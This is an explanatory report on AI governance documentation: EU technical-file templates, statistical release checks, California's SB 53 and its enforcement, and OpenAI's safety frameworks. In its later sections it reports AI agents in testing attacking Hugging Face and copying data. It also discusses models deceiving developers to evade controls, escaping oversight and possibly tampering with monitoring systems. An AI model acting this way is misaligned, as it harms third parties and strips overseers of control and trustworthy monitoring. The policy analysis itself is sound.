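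Stating the conditions in advance also makes it easier to tell when the report is out of date. If a company justified a release by saying that the model cannot plan an attack without expert help, and a later test shows that it can, the company must revise the report. For its most capable models, the company should also send an update at least every six months. The Code asks companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help people assess or reduce the risks.

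### TechOps: a template for each part of the work

Annex IV specifies what a file must contain but not who should write each part or when. TechOps, a set of open templates that Lucaj and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to settle this for high-risk systems. The team that collects the data fills in a data template, the team that trains the model fills in a model template, and the team that builds the product fills in an application template. The application template refers to the other two, so nobody has to copy their contents.

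| Task | TechOps fields | Matching information in Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | Origin, collection method, cleaning, labelling and versions | Where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them |
| Training | Model type, architecture and training settings | Development methods, design choices and architecture |
| Testing | Validation, test results and bias analysis | Test procedures, performance measures, logs and signed reports |
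| Deployment | Infrastructure, links to other systems and human oversight | Hardware, interaction with other systems and oversight measures |
| Monitoring | Performance in use, incidents and changes in the data | Monitoring after sale, and changes over the system's life |

Developers may use a dataset or model in products its makers don't know about. The data and model templates therefore have sections for suitable and unsuitable uses, and a section where later developers can add what they did with the dataset or model. Once the team finishes a version of a document, that version should not change, so that someone investigating a decision from last March can read the document as it was then.

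Lucaj and colleagues tried each template on a real case. They used the data template to document skin-tone labels on photographs of an online shop's customers. They used the model template for ALiSNet, a neural network that cuts customers' silhouettes out of photographs so that the shop can recommend clothing sizes. They used the application template for a system that watches construction sites for dangers such as missing protective equipment.

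ALiSNet shows how one team's documentation can create work for another. The model performed well across genders and skin tones, but its errors differed detectably by body shape. Even for the shapes with the largest errors, the average error was smaller than a trained person's usual error with a tape measure. But a small error in the silhouette can grow in later parts of the system, so the model team wrote in its documentation that the product team should probably test the complete system on different body shapes.

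Thirteen of the 15 people the researchers interviewed did not know what documentation the Act requires. Eight worried about entering the same information twice, and seven found the templates too extensive for someone with one specific task. Two developers did not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that control training, until the researchers explained that these can affect bias. One interviewee doubted that developers can predict inappropriate uses. Five found TechOps easier to follow technically than older templates, and people from law and management said it helped them talk to engineers.

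This is useful feedback on a design, but weak evidence that the templates work. Nine of the 15 participants were researchers, none is listed as a regulator or professional auditor, and the team recruited partly through the contacts of people it had already interviewed. One TechOps designer had also led the study behind the skin-tone data, so the example does not show how well someone unfamiliar with that work could use the templates. Nobody measured how long the templates take to complete, followed a team through several releases, or counted mistakes in finished files. The team promises "sufficient documentation for certifying compliance" in the paper's abstract, but accepts in the limitations section that the templates are unlikely to capture every practice in every field and may be too laborious to maintain.

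The mapping to Annex IV also omits pre-determined changes, which are changes a provider plans in advance. The researchers number the Act's requirements and attach those numbers to the template fields, but no field has the number for this requirement. They link the model template's retraining field to the history of changes instead. A provider that intends to retrain its system every year would need to add a field saying what may change and how the system will keep complying with the law.

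Two other templates designed with the Act in mind require less information. Hupont and colleagues' Use Case Cards (2024) record a system's intended purpose and the people involved. Golpayegani and colleagues' AI Cards (2024) summarise technical features and risk management in a format that both people and computers can read. Lucaj and colleagues consider both templates not detailed enough for a full technical file. That is fair for an authority checking Annex IV, but a team choosing between possible products needs something short, and a Use Case Card could help it work out the risk class before it has a model to document. AI Cards would suit an organisation comparing many systems, though neither template would show which dataset version produced a disputed result.

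### What pipelines can record by themselves

Developers often automate the steps from data to released model with a pipeline, a chain of programs that each pass their results to the next. *Reshaping the SDLC* describes the records such a pipeline can keep. Version control stores a snapshot of the data as well as the code. For each training run, a tracking tool saves the settings, the software environment and the results, and a model registry links the accepted run to the released version.

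A trained system's behaviour depends on more than its code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* treats a version as a combination of code, data, the rules for turning data into inputs, model weights, prompts and computing environment. If a company replaces only the data, it has a new version that may behave differently, even though the code is unchanged.

The pipeline can also enforce release checks. The developer sets a limit for each measure, such as an error rate, and the pipeline blocks any version that exceeds one. Since tests use a finite sample, a bad version can pass by luck. The paper therefore calls a check statistically sound at level δ if

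Pr(accept | the version is unacceptable) ≤ δ.

Suppose a hiring tool may miss at most 10% of qualified applicants, and the company tests it on 200 of them. If the company accepts up to 20 misses, a tool that really misses 12% would pass more than one time in five. To keep the chance of accepting a tool with a true miss rate of 10% or more below 5%, the company must allow no more than 12 misses. The file should therefore give the sample size and the rule, because readers can't tell from "passed the release check" alone how strict the test was.

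A program can copy versions, dates, settings, test scores and check results into the technical file. People still have to write the judgements:

- whether the training data suit the people who will use the system or face its decisions;
- which misuse the provider should expect;
- why it chose this performance measure and this limit;
- whether a recruiter can really overrule the tool under normal time pressure;
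- why the remaining risk is acceptable.

An accurate automatic record can become misleading over time. If applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot, the hiring tool's error rate may rise while every version number stays the same. The recorded score is still accurate for last year's test, but the provider can no longer present it as the tool's current performance. The provider should therefore date each score in the file and include fresh monitoring results alongside it.

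A language model could turn the records into readable prose, but it can also add sentences that no record supports. The developer can require each drafted sentence to cite the record behind it, and a program can then check the numbers against that record. Reasons are harder to check, because a language model asked why the team considered the data adequate can give a plausible answer even if nobody on the team considered the question. The people who made the decision should therefore write the reasons themselves, or at least confirm them from notes they took at the time.

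*Reshaping the SDLC* acknowledges that the evidence for this kind of engineering consists mostly of reviews, interviews, surveys and reports from single organisations, with few comparable experiments. It treats the direction of the change as well established, but not the size of any benefit. Its own proposal, which includes generated documentation, has not yet been evaluated in real organisations.

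### An illustration: retraining a hiring tool

A hypothetical company sells a model that reads job applications, and it retrains the model on a new year of data. Some customers use the model only to send each application to the right department, which this example treats as low-risk. Others use it to rank applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act.

| Task | Records at the low tier | Records at the high tier |
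|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Source and version of the new dataset | The same, with the selection rules, the labelling instructions, and the number of applicants in each group where the company may lawfully hold that information |
| Training | Versions of the code, data and model | The same, with all settings, the computing environment and the runs that the team discarded |
| Testing | Share of applications sent to the wrong department | Qualified applicants missed, overall and by group, with full logs and a signed report |
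| Release | Date and the name of the person who approved it | The result of every check, a signed approval and the reasons for accepting known faults |
| Monitoring | Corrections by customers | Regular results by group, decisions that recruiters overruled, incidents and the company's response |

The tasks are the same at both tiers. Most low-tier records need no extra effort because ordinary tools already save versions and dates. At the high tier, the company has to do more work as well as more writing. For example, it cannot report missed applicants by group unless it has run that test.

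Some months later, a reviewer checks the ranking tool's file. She splits it into 40 claims, looks for the record behind each one, and compares the version in the record with the version on sale.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a current record | 30 | 75% |
| Matches a superseded record | 6 | 15% |
| Matches no record | 4 | 10% |

So 75% of the file is current. The six superseded claims were true when written, but they describe the model before retraining. They include the old number of training applications and the share of qualified women that the old model missed. If the new results are in the registry, a program can replace all six claims, which would make 90% of the file current.

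The other four claims need more thought. One is that a recruiter reads every application before rejecting it, but the company has never collected evidence of this. Another is that the tool is unsuitable for senior posts. That may be sensible advice based on an engineer's experience, and the remedy is to write down the reason. A claim with no record behind it may still be true, but the reviewer cannot check it.

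The percentage gives every claim equal weight. An outdated telephone number and an outdated error rate for women each count once, though only the second could lead a customer to discriminate. It also does not account for anything missing from the file. If the company deleted all ten doubtful claims, the file would be 100% current but might be less useful. The reviewer therefore needs both the percentage and a list of what the file ought to cover, such as Annex IV.

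She could also save time by checking a random sample. Checking five of the 40 claims would give her a 78% chance of finding at least one that was superseded or unsupported, and checking ten would give her a 96% chance. This works only if she can see the records, because someone with just the finished file could read all 40 claims and find no fault.

### Stale documents in ordinary software

Software engineers have worked with outdated documents for decades. Lethbridge, Singer and Forward (2003), in *How Software Engineers Use Documentation*, combined three studies of how engineers use and update documents. They confirmed that engineers usually don't update documents as promptly or completely as managers recommend, but found that outdated documents often remain useful. For example, a description of a system's main parts can help a newcomer for years, even if some details have changed.

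*Software Documentation Issues Unveiled* (Aghajani et al., 2019) examined 878 items from mailing lists, a question-and-answer site, issue trackers and proposed code changes, and sorted the documentation problems into 162 types, including missing, wrong and outdated content. The follow-up, *Software Documentation: The Practitioners' Perspective* (2020), surveyed 146 practitioners about which problems matter to them and which documents help with which tasks. The first study shows what goes wrong but not how often, because people seldom post about documents that work.

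This research supports part of the lifecycle approach. Software documentation often goes out of date, and a file that updates itself when the model changes would avoid some of that. The finding that old documents can stay useful also suggests focusing updates on the content that goes out of date soonest. The hiring tool's error rates may be wrong after one round of retraining, while the explanation of why the tool exists may still be accurate after five. None of the three papers tested whether linking documents to tasks keeps them current, and they covered software in general rather than high-risk AI.

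Parnas and Clements (1986) argued in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* that no real project moves neatly from requirements to design to code. Customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge only during the work, and people make mistakes. They still advised engineers to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced. Mathematicians do the same when they leave the false starts out of a published proof, because readers want to understand the result without reliving its discovery.

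This seems to contradict the advice to write documents as the work happens. A well-organised account written afterwards would be easier to check than a file assembled from daily records, which could overwhelm the reader with abandoned experiments. Parnas and Clements wanted the documents to match the finished product and to record the alternatives the designers had rejected, with the reasons, so they were not recommending deception.

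However, false starts can be evidence about a system's safety. If a team tested the hiring tool six times and reported only the one test it passed, the report would omit the five failures, which a reviewer needs to know about. The reasonable solution is to write the tidy report, keep the original records unchanged, and link the two. Annex IV allows this, since the provider can describe the design in an orderly way but must also include the logs and all the test reports.

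### Can people fill in task-linked forms by rote?

Attaching a form to a task ensures that the form appears at the right time, but engineers can still treat it as an obstacle. An engineer who must describe the data before training can start may paste in last year's description, and the pipeline will start the run because the field is full. The experiment with DocML gives some support to this worry, since the tool did not help people correct the planted mistakes.

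The reply is strongest for facts that the pipeline already records. A program can fill in the dataset version, so the engineer has nothing to paste, and it can flag text that gives an old version. DocML did not compare the written claims with the results, so the experiment is not evidence against this kind of check.

Reasons and predictions are harder to protect from careless copying. The developer can ask for them in a few specific questions. "Which applicants does the new dataset contain too few of?" is harder to answer with last year's text than "Describe any limitations." Schnitzer and colleagues hold that two people who describe the same system should produce nearly the same description. A company could check its answers against this standard by asking a second engineer to answer the most important questions without seeing the first answers, then having the two discuss any differences.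 Two people can share a wrong assumption, but they are unlikely to paste the same careless answer if neither has seen the other's text or last year's file. Answering the questions twice takes time, so it makes sense for the ranking tool but not for the one that sorts applications by department.

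## California's SB 53: a legal duty to follow one's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, legally requires the largest frontier developers to write a safety framework and follow it. In the EU, companies agree to write one when they sign the Code of Practice. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. After vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most capable models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), advised the state to "trust but verify".

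SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover discrimination by a hiring tool, even one that rejects thousands of qualified women.

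### Tiers based on computing power and revenue

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Later training counts towards the compute total. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold.

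Like the EU's threshold for training compute, these thresholds do not measure danger directly, so the developer of a dangerous model just below them would have no duties under the law. A company with revenue of $400 million and a dangerous model has fewer duties than a company above the revenue threshold with a safer one. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

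These measures prevent a company from using optimistic assumptions to argue for a lower tier, as Boeing did with MCAS. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

The state decides which companies need a framework, and each company then decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may set several levels.

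### What developers must publish and report

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write it, publish it and comply with it | Review at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Release date, intended uses, restrictions, languages, types of output and contact details | The same, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the part played by outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Before or at the same time as release |
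| Risk from internal use | None | Summary of any assessment, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | Same | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty under the act | None | $1 million per violation | Not applicable |

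The transparency report can be part of a system card, so companies that already publish system cards may need to add little. A company must publish the report by the time it releases the model, but it can do both at once, and nobody outside the company has to read or approve the report first. This makes the report a weaker control than a requirement for approval before release.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The summaries about internal use are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish those assessments, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and would have set the maximum penalty at $10 million.

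Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its size depends on how serious the violation is. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. Several violations could cost more, but the statute does not specify how to count them. It also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it provides no penalty for failing to do either.

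### How a company's promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and incident response, and then to comply with what it wrote. The law does not prescribe tests or safeguards.

Suppose one company promises in its framework to give every new model the same 40 hacking tasks. If a model completes 20 or more, the framework requires an outside team to spend ten working days trying to bypass the safeguards, and a safety committee to approve the team's findings before release. A second company promises in its framework to evaluate hacking ability by appropriate methods and apply proportionate safeguards. Each company then builds a model that completes 24 tasks, gives an outside team only four days with it, and releases it.

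The first company has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't, since it could defend four days as appropriate. Yet both took the same risk, and the first had told the public more about what it planned to do.

Supporters of the approach can point out that developers know their models best and that tests soon go out of date. If a legislature wrote 40 hacking tasks into a statute, every new model might be able to complete them all a year later. A company can change its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

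The duty to comply should also make frameworks more accurate. A company that breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework risks a lawsuit as well as the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary promise. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to ask the engineers, before the company publishes the framework, whether they can do what the draft describes. This removes one of Meyer and Rowan's causes of decoupling, because the people who know the work can write the rules.

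Critics may still expect this duty to produce bad frameworks. Lawyers who remove false promises may also remove true ones, because the company might one day break any specific promise. Engineers may intend to give an outside team ten days, for example, but "a suitable period" is legally safer. A company might also put its more ambitious commitments in a separate voluntary document. Anthropic publishes its legal compliance framework separately from its voluntary policy. When the documents are separate, readers have to work out which promises are legally enforceable.

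A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. The statute allows 30 days to publish a material change, so it seems a company could relax a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish the change weeks later. It would have to give a justification, but the justification would not need an agency's approval.

The statute limits vagueness in two ways. First, developers can be penalised for failing to publish a compliant framework, and one that omits any of the ten subjects, or says almost nothing about it, might not comply. Second, large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. A statement is excused if it was reasonable and made in good faith. This defence covers only statements, so the company that allowed four days instead of ten could not use it to excuse the shorter period.

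These limits are probably too weak to make companies write specific promises. The statute does not expressly give any agency the power to set a minimum level of detail, and its list of subjects can seem more demanding than it is. For example, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that frameworks must "include independent assessments". The statute requires a company only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to state in each transparency report how far they were involved, and a company could apparently answer that they were not.

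A researcher could test which argument is right by counting the specific promises in each company's frameworks before and after January 2026. If the law mainly removes promises that companies never kept, their conduct should match the remaining promises more closely. If it rewards vagueness, the frameworks should contain fewer promises that anyone could check, and some of the missing ones should be promises that companies used to keep.

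### What the Carnegie report asks of California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the choices California faces in implementing the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while the risks are still uncertain. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims.

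They list how detailed frameworks should be among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. More detail lets outsiders check more, but publishing the exact hacking tasks could help attackers, or help a developer train a model to pass them, and detailed methods soon become outdated. One compromise would be to publish what the company tests for, which result triggers which action, who decides and how long each step takes. The test questions could stay in records that an authorised inspector may see. The first company's framework in the example above does roughly this.

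Verification is harder because the statute provides few tools for it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law does not give it the power to inspect their test logs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably, but they also conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

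According to the report, three of its contributors took new jobs after finishing their work on it. Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the expert group behind the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is now at OpenAI. People close to the law's design are less likely than outsiders to conclude that its basic approach was wrong, though these contributors' knowledge is useful and their moves do not show that the conclusions are biased.

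### Who checks the documents in three states

According to a 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The 2030 start date was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

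The act relies more on employees to report problems. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. However, covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a member of the safety team, but an engineer on another team who notices that someone skipped a promised test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The final bill also left out contractors.

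New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks but check compliance differently. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This gives one agency a continuing reason to read the documents and compare companies. The office's value will depend on its staff and on how much material it can obtain beyond what companies publish.

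Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California abandoned a similar requirement that would have begun in 2030. An auditor can spend weeks inside one company, which a small state office would struggle to do for every developer. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose the contract.

*US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a 2026 California law that creates a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations", which can test frontier models before release. These tests don't examine the company's conduct, so an outside organisation might find that a finished model is reasonably safe without learning that the developer skipped its own safety committee, or that an earlier version escaped during training. The state would need to check both the model and the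 company's conduct to know whether the company had followed its framework.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why lawmakers have moved cautiously. Several large developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53, so requiring one changed little for them, but an outside audit of how they follow it is a bigger change.

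### What an auditor would have to inspect

As with the hiring tool's technical file, an auditor needs the records behind the published documents. To test the promise of ten working days, for example, the auditor could look at when the outside team's access to the model began and ended. Logs showing access from Monday to Thursday would contradict a report that the team completed the promised work. For the framework as a whole, the auditor would need:

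- a list of all the frontier models that the company trained or used internally, compiled from computing and access records so that the safety team cannot leave one out;
- the original test logs, including failed and abandoned runs, with the exact version of the model in each;
- dated records of release decisions, including objections and earlier drafts of the conclusions;
- alerts from the monitoring systems, and what staff did about them;
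- files on all security incidents, including those that the company decided not to report;
- the unredacted versions of the published documents.

The auditor should choose which models and decisions to examine, because a company that chooses the sample can pick its best work. It would also help to interview engineers without their managers present and to repeat one or two important tests. Repeating tests can reveal differences that need explaining, such as a released model completing 24 hacking tasks for the auditor but 12 in the company's report.

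Model weights and hacking tests are valuable to thieves, so an auditor with this access may have to work on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. An auditor who depends on the company's computers must also check that the logs are complete. Monitoring systems need particular attention because a capable model might interfere with them.

Even a thorough compliance audit would not show whether the framework is any good. An auditor could honestly confirm that the second company had used "appropriate methods", because almost any method qualifies. The law could instead require auditors to list the promises they could not test. Companies would then have a reason to avoid vague wording, since customers and regulators could see how much of the framework the audit had covered.

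### Enforcement in 2026 and models still in training

The first major case against a frontier developer in California after SB 53 took effect relied at least partly on older laws. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the July cyberattack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

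The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem at every major AI lab. Without a court ruling on these claims, the case does not show whether California can hold a company to its framework.

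The remedies depend on which law the state sues under. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Four hundred of those penalties would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But SB 53's penalty is only monetary, and a court order to change how a company tests its models could matter more than a fine. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

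The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and it counts other harm if a catastrophic risk has materialised. Agents that break into another company and copy its data may meet neither condition. The developer would still have to report the event if a model had deceived the developer to get round its controls, the deception took place outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute every part of that definition, and the state might receive no report in the meantime.

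SB 53 is also hard to apply to models in training. The transparency report is due only when a company releases a model, and the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services cover risk from internal use. The statute does not define internal use, so a company could argue that a model under evaluation is not yet in use. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, but the company decides what to promise about them.

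In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to this stage. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal controls. Engadget adds that OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but this must refer to SB 1047, because SB 53 dates from 2025.

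The proposal would cover events far smaller than a catastrophe. It would also make developers produce records during training, a stage at which the July attack showed that a model can already do harm outside the company. OpenAI had its own reasons to support the proposal, since it was already promising stronger safeguards after the attack and a change in the law would make its competitors pay for similar ones. Those reasons don't make the proposal a bad one. But the passages Engadget quotes concern monitoring and security, and if only the developer sees the monitoring, the state would depend on the developer to report what it found.

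## OpenAI: two frameworks and the models released under them

OpenAI has two frameworks that grade its models by the harm they could do. It uses the Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so the same promise may carry more legal weight in the Frontier Governance Framework than in the Preparedness Framework.

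### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two levels. A model rated High would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on a large scale. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI removed the earlier low and medium levels because they had played no part in carrying out the policy.

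Before a release, staff run automated tests and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. A model that reaches a test's preset score may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model is High or Critical. It can ask for slower work first, such as testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk.

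The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can review decisions, the board itself can reverse them, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The two reports therefore inform a decision that can block a release, but everyone who can make or reverse that decision works for the company or sits on its board.

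For Critical models, OpenAI promises to act earlier, by halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document gives examples of High safeguards and lists High security controls, but it includes no Critical ones.

### Tiers 1 to 3

OpenAI published its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying parts of that framework to specific legal duties. The new document is the framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of a fuller framework in the EU.

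The two scales are easiest to compare on hacking.

| Preparedness level | Governance tier | What the model can do | What the Preparedness Framework requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tier 1 | Give help that is publicly available anyway, or material technical help with attacks by known methods | No special safeguards |
| High | Tier 2 | Remove bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Stronger security, protection against misuse before external release, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
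| Critical | Tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

OpenAI describes tier 3 in almost the same words as Critical, so a model that meets one description should meet the other. Tier 2 is close to High but somewhat narrower. Its description refers to a substantial boost for small organisations, and OpenAI's examples include technical novelty and long, stealthy campaigns, which the High threshold does not mention. A model that only automated well-known attacks in large numbers could qualify as High, but people could disagree about whether it belonged in tier 2.

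The scales differ more for other risks.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Three tiers, with tiers 2 and 3 in nearly the same words as High and Critical |
| AI that speeds up AI research | High and Critical | No separate tiers; part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | No levels, though OpenAI studies related abilities such as long-range autonomy | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls largely exploratory |
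| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | No tiers |

The frameworks also cover different scales of harm. The newer one applies to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet OpenAI reused the older thresholds for hacking and biological weapons with few changes. It may believe that the same abilities lead to harm at both scales. But a model could plausibly contribute to an attack that killed 60 people before it reached a threshold chosen with thousands of casualties in mind.

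OpenAI ties particular safeguards to the High and Critical levels, but it does not tie any particular safeguard or document to tier 2 or tier 3. The tables of tiers contain only descriptions and examples. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards for the model's abilities and use. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and to record why it accepts the risk and what could undermine those reasons.

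### GPT-5.3-Codex and one row of a table

In February 2026, about three months before the second framework existed, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for hacking. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to apply safeguards that the rating required. The Midas Project argued that the failure violated both OpenAI's own policy and SB 53, which had been in force for a month.

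The dispute is about the row for High hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The risks in one column are that criminals could attack on a larger scale and that a model might get round OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI introduces the second risk with the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it. The safeguards in another column include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally.

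The Midas Project said a High rating was enough to require this protection. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that also have long-range autonomy. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

The row partly supports OpenAI's position. Only the second risk concerns a model acting on its own, and OpenAI links that risk to autonomy. If a model cannot work for long without direction, safeguards against it escaping control may add little.

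Other parts of the document fit this reading badly. The safeguards column includes conditions, such as "for external deployment", but autonomy is not among them. In a separate table, OpenAI plans a misalignment report for models with long-range autonomy that are High in any of the three abilities. If the protection in the hacking row also depended on autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to add it to that row alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, also treated hacking as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

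The most useful evidence is in an appendix, where OpenAI lists five claims that can show adequate protection against a misaligned model, including that the model lacks the autonomy to do the harm. This suggests that staff are meant to demonstrate weak autonomy in a Safeguards Report rather than treat it as a reason to leave the subject out. OpenAI might then have met the requirement by writing up its autonomy tests and having the Safety Advisory Group judge whether they were good enough.

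According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Success at those tasks does not prove that a model could run a whole cyberattack, which may also involve deceiving people. When nobody can measure an ability well, the assessment depends on how the company handles uncertainty. OpenAI later wrote in its governance framework that it had sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. When it assessed the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, however, it accepted indirect tests and expert opinion as evidence.

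OpenAI explained its interpretation in the model's system card. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of that card. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards" and gave readers no reason to suspect a dispute. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

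The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Preparedness Framework's procedure for changes starts with a review by the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI instead explained the rule in the report on the first model for which its meaning mattered. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the rule was unambiguous. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, and she points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

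The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but that alone would not prove a violation. The disputed protection applies to large-scale internal use, so an investigator would have to establish how widely OpenAI's staff had used the model and what the Safeguards Report contained. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A similar complaint would be harder to bring now, because OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document does not specifically require protection against misalignment at tier 2.

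### Did OpenAI promise to publish tiers?

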